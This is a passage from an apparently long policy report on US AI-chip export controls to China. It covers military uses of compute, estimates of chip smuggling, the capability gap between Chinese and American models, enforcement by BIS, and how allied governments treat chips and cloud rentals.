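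| Northwestern Polytechnical University, April 2026 | Rental of at least 24 A100s | 1 per cent | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |
| National University of Defense Technology | A cluster of 474 nodes for about $55 million | 160 per cent, if each node held eight A100s | Not specified |

Northwestern Polytechnical does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes its contracts. The university also bought two H200s outright in October for its management school, so military-linked buyers do not always intend a military use.

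The cluster in the last row is the exception. On the table's assumption, it could do as much arithmetic in about 80 days as it took to train DeepSeek-V3. One purchase of that size matters more than dozens of purchases of single servers.

Procurement records are also limited as evidence, because a request for bids does not prove that anyone delivered the chips. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the tenders, papers and patents examined in an earlier Reuters investigation did not show whether the chips had left the United States before the restrictions began. McFaul and Bresnick say that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips, and that many requests specify Chinese technology.

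Most importantly, a request for chips does not show that the buyer needs them. The F-22's designers did not need their supercomputers, and a Chinese laboratory that asks for sixteen H100s may likewise just want its results sooner. Showing a significant contribution would require an estimate of what the laboratory would lose by using older or Chinese chips, which none of these studies provides.

### What the most capable models add

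Cyber operations provide better evidence that general AI capability matters to armed forces. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attacks succeeded in only a few cases. The group needed no restricted chips of its own because it used an American company's model.

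Chinese models have improved since then. In September, an American AI developer found that the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Entity List, could build complete, working attacks on software flaws without human help (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The developer rated this ability as comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone can download and run such a model.

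The committees add that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. At $3 per chip-hour, $3,000 would pay for eight chips for about five days. No plausible export control could keep an army from getting so little computing power. Chip controls could limit this kind of danger only by making it harder for a company such as Zhipu to train the model in the first place. Even that might not work for Zhipu, because it reportedly trains some models on Huawei's chips, and federal investigators have found that major Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models by collecting those models' answers.

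The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about amateurs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trial is a poor guide to the current level of risk. It is also a poor measure of what a government with its own virologists would gain. Help for amateurs is a stronger argument for safeguards on the models than for keeping chips out of China. Specialised tools can also be dangerous without much computing power, like the drug-discovery program that ran on a 2015 MacBook.

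### The "LLM Mirage"

*The LLM Mirage*, by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), challenges the premise most directly. It criticises the belief that an AI system, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots, is dangerous mainly because of how much computing power went into it. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials began with real concerns about weapons and cyber-attacks, but wrote the rules around chips and operations because they could count these, whereas intentions and future uses were hard to measure. In their view, limiting computing power gradually became the objective because nobody had defined the harm precisely.

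Gupta and Reddie also argue that the controls are easy to abandon because the government has never said what their thresholds protect against, so it does not have to explain what it gives up by changing them. The Commerce Department withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule without discussing which weapons the rule might have prevented. Months later, the administration approved H200 sales to China.

That is a fair description of the H200 decision, although a better definition would not have forced a different result. President Trump could still have accepted a known military risk in return for revenue or better relations with Beijing, but Congress would have had an estimate of that risk to debate.

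Gupta and Reddie's other main claim is that important military systems need little compute. Ukraine's armed forces use small AI models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a compact computer that can fit in a drone. The models have millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest language models. Gupta and Reddie estimate that the Orin has about a fourteenth of the H200's power, which implies a TPP of roughly 1,100. The American entry for AI chips, 3A090, does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, so it does not cover the Orin.

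They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise parts of American and allied warships. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker, Glickman and colleagues (2024) found that it marks the radar systems on Arleigh Burke-class destroyers, whereas academic datasets usually mark whole ships. The researchers trained a model on Zhousidun to assess what the dataset's creators could do. The Ukrainian case is stronger evidence because it concerns equipment in use. Zhousidun shows that someone prepared the data for a targeting system, but not that the PLA has one that works. The researchers inferred the dataset's link to ShanghaiTech University from a username.

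Another of their examples is less convincing. Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American rules. But DeepSeek used H800s, modified H100s that the 2022 threshold allowed. This shows that the threshold was badly drawn, not that DeepSeek could have managed without powerful chips.

Gupta and Reddie propose defining "AI weaponization" by intent and capability instead of compute. An AI system qualifies if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or if it has the immediate capability to do so. A system also qualifies if it substantially reduces the skill, time or resources needed to achieve these effects. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify.

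The definition would cover a small targeting model that current thresholds miss, but also a great many large models. Gupta and Reddie include any system that can generate attacks on previously unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended, so the most capable commercial models of 2026 would probably qualify. Training those models takes a lot of compute, which restores much of the case for controlling chips.

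The definition is also hard to apply when a chip is sold, because the model the buyer will train does not exist yet. Gupta and Reddie propose testing combinations of data, algorithms and hardware on dangerous tasks, and revising the chip thresholds according to the results. Such tests could show the least computing power that each important application needs, as the supercomputer study tried to do. Some applications, though, will need only a Jetson Orin or something weaker. The United States would then have to license ordinary electronics or accept that export controls cannot prevent those uses.

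### General capability and large-scale use

Defenders of the controls can accept the Ukrainian example. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, agrees that several military applications, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips, but argues that combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions do need advanced computing. On this view, the controls are meant to limit China's general AI capability and how widely its armed forces can use it, rather than to block every simpler use, such as drones that recognise tanks.

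Analysing video from thousands of cameras takes more computing power than analysing video from one. A small computer on a drone can analyse that drone's video. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, had far more drone footage to process, and it found that the department's existing computers were completely unsuited to AI algorithms, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*.

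Processing text takes less computing power than the argument about scale suggests. At the rate DeepSeek disclosed, the PLA would need about six H800s to summarise a million intercepted messages a day in 500 tokens (about 375 words) each. Newer systems that reason at length or work for hours on one task need many more chips per user, but a military headquarters has far fewer users than a public chatbot, so several hundred chips could support a lot of staff work.

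Large amounts of compute therefore matter most for training the models, and in China commercial companies do most of that training. McFaul and Bresnick conclude from the PLA's use of DeepSeek and Alibaba models that slowing these companies will also slow the armed forces that adopt their products. This is the best military argument for controlling chips going to civilian buyers, and it does not require proof that the buyer is secretly working for the PLA.

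But the argument holds only if the PLA has no equally good model to use instead. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built an intelligence tool on an older version of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download. If American and European companies publish models as good as China's, delaying a Chinese developer by a year may set the PLA back by much less. The delay also matters little if the armed forces take several years to connect any new model to their sensors, weapons and procedures.

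The amount of compute that matters is also disputed. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts should compare leading laboratories rather than national totals, and that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which it puts at about 100,000 chips. If so, controls are more likely to reduce the number of Chinese companies at the frontier than to keep all of them away from it, and the PLA may need only one such company.

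Compute is plausibly a major element of military capability where armed forces depend on the most capable general models, most clearly in cyber operations. The case is weak for drones and propaganda, and for nuclear design it depends on the chip and the calculation. A single TPP threshold does not distinguish among these uses.

### Keeping a military lead and keeping an economic one

American officials also want the United States to stay ahead in AI for reasons that have little to do with the PLA. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an economic and military struggle, and of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop frontier models "for military and civilian purposes". BIS's mission statement, printed on its press releases, includes economic objectives and "continued U.S. strategic technology leadership".

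A country with a stronger AI industry has more engineers, money and equipment to draw on in a war. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025), which advocates tighter controls, concludes that any export of advanced AI chips to China must be understood as supporting its military. Taken that far, the argument would also cover electricity equipment, cars and anything else that makes China richer, so it needs some limit, such as evidence that a particular model or chip would improve a particular military capability within a few years.

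The January policy on the H200 shows that the motives for controlling chip exports have become mixed. The Federal Register notice refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. Such delays would make no difference to a Chinese missile designer. The condition makes sense if the aim is to keep more computing power in the United States than in China, which could have military value. It also resembles the EAR's separate "short supply" controls, which restrict exports of a few goods, such as unprocessed western red cedar, for reasons unrelated to weapons.

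An AI chip remains dual-use even if a government restricts it for economic reasons, because armies can still use it. But the military use then explains only why the government can apply dual-use law, and its actual reason for refusing a licence may be commercial. Such a control is trade policy carried out by a dual-use licensing office. It may still be lawful in the United States, where the EAR are not limited to dual-use items and the statute allows controls for foreign policy as well as security.

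The Act does mention technological leadership, but mostly as a reason to limit controls. It says that national security requires the United States to lead in science and manufacturing, that this leadership requires American companies to be competitive in world markets, and that officials should avoid controls that damage this leadership. Congress was warning against harm to American exporters, and the passage gives little basis for using controls to hold back foreign competitors.

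The distinction between military and commercial purposes matters more outside the United States. World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export restrictions but make an exception for essential security interests, and China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement are supposed to select items for control based on their military importance. The Netherlands or Japan might give up sales to keep a weapons programme from getting better computers, but they have much less reason to do so to protect an American AI company's market share.

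One way to tell whether a control is mainly military or mainly economic is to consider what would lead officials to drop it. The motive is mainly military if they would drop the control after learning that older chips are just as good for the military work, and mainly economic if they would keep it because Chinese chatbots were taking customers from American ones. BIS has not published the kind of evidence that would let an outsider apply this test.

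### What the recommender exemption concedes

The exemption for commercial recommender systems is some evidence that the November rule has more than an economic purpose. Recommender systems are central to ByteDance's business, and a government that mainly wanted to weaken Chinese technology companies would be unlikely to exempt them.

BIS treats these systems as less of a threat, and so concedes that a large amount of compute is not dangerous in itself. Supporters of restricting chips by country favoured it largely because nobody could reliably separate civilian from military use after delivery, but BIS now expects data-centre operators to separate at least one civilian use from the rest.

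If function is what matters, it is odd that the exemptions stop at recommenders. A Chinese hospital group training a model to read X-rays, or a weather company training one to predict typhoons, needs a licence above the threshold. BIS can approve such projects case by case, and a short list of exemptions is easier to police than a long one. But the rule's default is still to scrutinise these uses and not shopping or video feeds.

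The choice also fits badly with the worry about disinformation. In 2024 Congress passed a law to force the sale of TikTok's American business, partly because members feared that Beijing could use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. A recommender determines what millions of people see, which makes it at least as useful for propaganda as a model that writes fake articles. BIS could answer that renting out chips to run a recommender gives Beijing no new control over it, but that would also be true of many other civilian models the rule covers.

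## What the controls have achieved and what they cost

The chip controls could leave China with fewer chips, weaker AI models or a less capable military, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Chinese developers might build good models with few chips, and the military might fail to make use of those models. The evidence is strongest on chips and weakest on military capability, which matters most to the case for the controls.

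### How many restricted chips reached China

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit adjusts for speed, so a B200 counts as a little more than two H100s.

Epoch AI's final figure combines two estimates of the trade, one based on supply and the other on demand. For the supply estimate, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then increased the result to 530,000, on the assumption that investigators and reporters had noticed about a quarter of the trade. For the demand estimate, it multiplied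 the number of vendors selling restricted chips inside China by the number each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

The detection rate is close to a guess, influenced by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. With everything else unchanged, a rate of 10 per cent would raise the supply-side estimate to about 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 per cent would cut it to about 170,000.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion total did.

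The other case is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If both companies are right, Epoch AI's total of alleged diversions falls by about two-fifths.

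Courts have confirmed only a small part of this. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. The chief executive of Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company linked to about 10,000 chips, has pleaded not guilty. Seizures are smaller still. In October, Malaysia intercepted servers worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

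Other estimates of smuggling are broadly similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in 2023 that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly the low thousands (CNAS, 2023). It later estimated that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then projected the trade through 2025.

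| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears because they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the demand side, so an error in the original guess about vendors would affect all three.

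Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. But customs records from two countries rarely match, and the category includes ordinary servers.

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote on 12 November that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. That much power would run about 1.1 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, or 750,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Both figures are well above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis's estimate may cover most of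 an additional year of smuggling.

The 1.5-gigawatt figure came from a proprietary model that SemiAnalysis sells, and the article gave no margin of error. Three weeks later, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) provided some supporting evidence. China reported 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reported sending to China, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first ships them. Servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is what AI servers cost. *No Red Flags* estimated the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, using only public statistics. The prices are good evidence that many of these were AI servers, but they don't show which chips were inside or whether any had a licence.

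Tom's Hardware reported that when Chinese companies planned data centres with 115,000 restricted chips, people familiar with US investigations doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case now allege a single scheme not far below that size.

Jensen Huang had also said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled into China. His testimony makes smuggling hard to deny, but it doesn't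 help establish whether the number of chips is closer to 200,000 or two million.

### Whether China has fewer chips than it would have had

The controls may still have reduced the number of chips in China, despite smuggling on this scale. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and 3 per cent of the world's, which puts China's total at about 8 or 9 per cent of the world's. In 2023, when it could still sell the A800 and H800 to China, Nvidia said that China and other restricted destinations had been producing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue.

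China's share would probably have fallen anyway, because American cloud companies increased their spending so quickly. But Chinese companies have paid smugglers 50 to 100 per cent above the manufacturer's price in some deals, and few would do that if they could buy all the chips they wanted legally. In those deals the controls work partly like a tax, with the extra money going to smugglers.

Chinese companies also got many chips legally. Before April 2025 they imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s. Epoch AI puts this at around 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 220,000 H100s, though that conversion understates their value for running models because it ignores the H20's fast memory. Under the newer H200 policy, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 chips had reached mainland China by November 2026.

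None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent's deal in Japan, which Tan values at $1.2 billion, covers 15,000 B200s, with about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s. That one rental nearly matched the computing power of all the H200s that China had received under licence. INF Tech used 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, equal to about 5,000 H100s, to train systems for financial and scientific work. Both arrangements were legal when the companies made them. INF Tech's chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in less than a month. Tan considers them orders of magnitude too few to train a frontier model, which is fair if that means the largest American models.

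Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the hardware controls alone could have denied China much more than they did, and the November rule on rentals could have a large effect unless operators and customers find ways around it.

### How far Chinese chips fill the gap

Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but Huawei compensates by using more of them. SemiAnalysis describes a Huawei system that connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell. The system delivers 300,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which is a TPP of about 12,500 per chip, roughly four-fifths of an H100's. It is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses about four times as much power. Because China can build power stations quickly, the extra power use is more an inconvenience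 than a barrier.

The harder limit is how many chips Chinese factories can make, and estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to be able to make millions in a single year, but expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold it back the next year. Some of the difference may come from the processors that Taiwan's TSMC made for Huawei through an intermediary, since these could go into Chinese chips without using Chinese factory capacity.

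The shortages had not ended by late 2026. In September Huawei brought its next training chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie 2026). Huawei has 43 per cent of the advanced capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and its rival Cambricon has 11 per cent, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. About fifteen Chinese AI chip companies compete for the same production line. No Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and Huawei has not named the source of the memory it ships, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026).

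Analysts nevertheless expect Chinese suppliers to take 90 per cent of their home market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. That would be a share of legal sales in a market where Washington and Beijing have both blocked most imports, so it is weak evidence of whether Chinese developers have as many chips as they want.

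### The gap between Chinese and American models

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind range from trivial to very large, mostly because they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading US models, across five fields | About 8 months |
| June | Leading Chinese and US models, overall performance | 6 per cent |
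| July | Kimi K3 and the leading US models, cyber-attack tests | 32.2 against 76.2 per cent |
| October | Leading Chinese and US models, overall performance | About 3 per cent |

The April figure comes from CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The June figure is from Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported in ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which gives the average over the previous year as 10 to 15 per cent. The July scores are from a UK–US study described in Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The October figure is from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper.

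Two models can score within a few percentage points of each other on a test and still differ greatly in ability. On one set of mathematics problems that CAISI used, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 96, because the problems were too easy to separate them. On a private test that required models to rewrite programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44. CAISI combined its results using a statistical method from school testing that estimates both the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. By that measure, GPT-5.5 had about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

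CAISI is part of the department that administers the controls, so it has some interest in the result. But it chose its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 properly. DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI's put it level with models that were eight months old. Eight months seems the better estimate for that spring, though V4 is no longer a current model and the gap may have changed since.

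The gap is months and not years, which is puzzling if chips matter so much. One explanation is that Chinese developers use their chips more efficiently. Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that better software had eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to protect. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent ran on H20s, chips that needed no licence at the time. CAISI's results give this argument some support, because DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But these comparisons rely on the prices developers charge, which can be below cost. American developers can also copy published techniques and apply them to many more chips.

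To explain the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, American officials emphasise distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It spares a developer from discovering everything itself and needs little data. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, could greatly improve much smaller models. Federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts quoted in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also credit efficiency. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official called distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

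DeepSeek V4 did well on familiar tests and worse on private ones, as one would expect from distillation. But tuning the model to well-known tests, or publishing only its best results, would produce the same pattern. Distillation also cannot easily take a developer past the model it copies, which would help explain why Chinese models follow so closely without overtaking.

A simpler explanation is that Chinese developers have more good chips than the rules were meant to allow. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, although a chip rented legally in Malaysia would presumably leave the same signs as one smuggled into China. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, but Moonshot disputes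 the documents.

These explanations are compatible but have different implications for policy. If efficiency explains most of the small gap, stricter chip controls will achieve less each year. If smuggling and rentals explain most of it, enforcement could widen the gap considerably. If distillation explains most of it, American companies need to protect access to their models, and more chip controls would not address the cause. The available evidence does not show how much each contributes. But smuggling and rentals deserve more weight than they got in 2024, because *Whack-a-Chip* appeared before anyone had documented them on anything like the present scale.

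### Whether China's army is weaker for it

No public study estimates what the People's Liberation Army could do today if it had been free to buy American chips. Its procurement records show that units wanted those chips, and WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that universities with close defence ties, such as Tsinghua, have obtained them. The controls are least likely to stop a military laboratory that needs sixteen chips, because it can outbid commercial customers for a tiny share of a large illegal market.

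Cyber operations are the best place to look for an effect of the controls. Kimi K3's score in July was less than half the American average, but by September an American developer rated Zhipu's newest model only about five months behind. A lead of that length has some value, because companies that act quickly can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws in their software before a foreign army has an equivalent.

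### What would have happened without the controls

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if China had been able to buy chips freely. They also cannot isolate the controls' effect by simply comparing China before and after October 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and demand for AI chips rose everywhere.

The controls also kept changing, so a Chinese model released in early 2026 was developed with chips that its developer bought or rented under several different sets of rules. The United States has restricted both the sale and the large-scale rental of its best chips for less than three weeks, so the performance of Chinese models to date cannot show whether that combination works.

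Beijing's decisions make the effect of the US controls even harder to measure. China's government held up H200 imports and discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed sales again, so the controls don't account for all of the chips missing from China.

The controls have probably slowed some Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. The prices that smugglers charge also support this conclusion. Estimating the delay in months would require assumptions that nobody can test.

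### Lost sales and faster substitution

The clearest cost is Nvidia's. When Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer needed, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter. It expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter. Nvidia's revenue for that financial year still exceeded $200 billion. It was selling its newer chips as fast as its suppliers could make them, so those it could not sell to China usually went to other customers, but few customers outside China wanted the H20.

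The best empirical study, a 2024 paper by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the market after the controls were announced, a combined loss of some $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell, and the researchers found no sign that the suppliers had replaced the lost Chinese customers with American or allied ones. The study mostly concerns controls on particular Chinese companies before the boom in AI chips, so its results may not apply to Nvidia, whose market value has risen more than tenfold since October 2022.

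The longer-term drawback is that Chinese chipmakers gain customers, money and experience. Developers who adapt their software to Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia even if the controls end. How much the controls contributed is uncertain, because China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls began. They probably sped up a policy that Beijing would have pursued anyway.

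Weaker Chinese developers could also mean some losses for American companies. Patel and colleagues note that many American start-ups build on Chinese models that anyone can download, and benefit from the techniques that Chinese researchers publish. Losing these benefits would be a real economic cost, but by raising it, Patel and colleagues also concede that renting chips to Chinese developers improves their models.

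### Data centres since November

Cloud operators in South-East Asia began to lose business before the remote access rule appeared. On 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Lenders were reacting to the smuggling investigations and to the expectation of new controls, so the rule did not cause the whole slowdown.

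The disruption has since spread. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. It is too early to tell which projects are delayed and which will not go ahead. Local operators have the most to lose, because the exemption for companies with American parents may let American cloud providers take over some of the business.

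Data on the cost of compliance are scarcer. Much of the burden falls on companies that have to establish where chips are and who is using them, which the Megaspeed audit shows can be hard even for the manufacturer. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

### How much BIS can enforce

BIS relied on Nvidia for that audit partly because it has few staff. Tan cites GAO assessments that enforcing the hardware controls alone already strains the agency's resources. In 2024, one BIS officer still covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. The agency's budget, which pays for licensing and policing every kind of dual-use export, was about $190 million in fiscal year 2025. Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget.

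More money would not solve every enforcement problem, because BIS's officers need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect a data centre, and a visit shows only where the servers were that day. Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits. But the agency now also has to judge licence applications from data centres around the world, many due before 17 February 2027, while it processes H200 licences and investigates older cases. The number of chips that reach China next year may depend more on how many people BIS can assign to this work than on another change to the thresholds.

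## How other governments treat chips and cloud services

Malaysian customs officers can seize AI chips only under Malaysian law, so the reach of American controls depends partly on whether other governments control the same items. Most other governments have focused on the machines that make chips and have barely regulated the rental of computing power.

### Why the Wassenaar lists do not settle the matter

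Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, has to agree before an item goes on its lists. CSIS noted in early 2025 that members usually get one chance a year to add items, and that an addition can take up to three years even when nobody is obstructing it. The members agreed on revised lists in December 2025, so the system still works for some items, though it works badly for any that Moscow might want to use as leverage.

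Removing Russia would not solve the whole problem. Wassenaar's founding document says it "will not be directed against any state or group of states", so members could agree on a technical description of an AI chip but not on a rule that singles out companies headquartered in China. Each government would also still decide for itself which licences to refuse.

The lists include fast computers, but the speed measure that members approved in 2005 counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. A server full of Nvidia's B300s, which are built for the shorter numbers that AI uses, would therefore rank far below one full of older H100s.

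### Matching national controls

Governments that want to act without Russia use an approach that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded states agree on the wording of a control-list entry, and each then puts it into its own national law. In September 2024, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and the know-how for the newest type of transistor, though the package did not include AI chips. To encourage other countries to adopt equivalent controls, it let those that had done so receive most of these items without an American licence.

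In the best-known case, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after talks with Washington. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands for advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Both governments announced their plans in March, but the Japanese rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. CSIS cites a Financial Times analysis of customs data in which China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023.

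The allied rules were also narrower. They did not stop Dutch or Japanese engineers from helping Chinese chip factories, and Japan did not refuse licences by default. CSIS thinks allies generally have the legal power to add AI chips to their control lists, and that a lack of willingness and enforcement capacity is as much of an obstacle as the law.

List controls alone can be easy to avoid. When Japan began requiring licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved some production to subsidiaries there, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. This was legal because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. This workaround is less practical for AI chips because companies can't move an advanced chip factory in a few months.

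### Six governments compared

The European Union's common control list, Annex I to its dual-use regulation, used to follow the multilateral regimes closely. An update that took effect in November 2025 added items that the Wassenaar Arrangement had been unable to adopt, including quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits. Member states can also control unlisted items on public security or human rights grounds, as the Netherlands did with its lithography rules.

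| Government | Does it list AI chips? | Does it control remote use? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Some advanced computing circuits, since November 2025 | Only technical help for weapons programmes and certain military uses |
| Netherlands | Through the EU list; its own 2023 rules cover chipmaking equipment | As for the EU |
| United Kingdom | Not among its national additions of April 2024, which included quantum computers | Mainly technical help for weapons programmes |
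| Japan | Not among its 2023 additions | Help for weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Bases its list mainly on the multilateral regimes | Help for weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Bases its list mainly on the multilateral regimes; restricts some Chinese buyers | Help for weapons of mass destruction |

The right-hand column is uniform because these countries mostly treat services as BIS did before October 2022. CSIS found that the allies it surveyed, which did not include Britain, controlled services only where the services would help with weapons of mass destruction. None of them accepted the American view that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could count as that kind of help.

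Under EU law, exporting includes sending controlled software or technical drawings out of the EU electronically, or making them available to a person outside it. A German engineer who puts controlled drawings on a server for a customer in Brazil may therefore need a licence. This definition does not cover renting processors in Frankfurt to a customer in Shenzhen who uploads its own code, because the customer receives no controlled software or drawings. British guidance on cloud storage likewise concerns who can open controlled files. This approach is close to the position BIS took in 2009.

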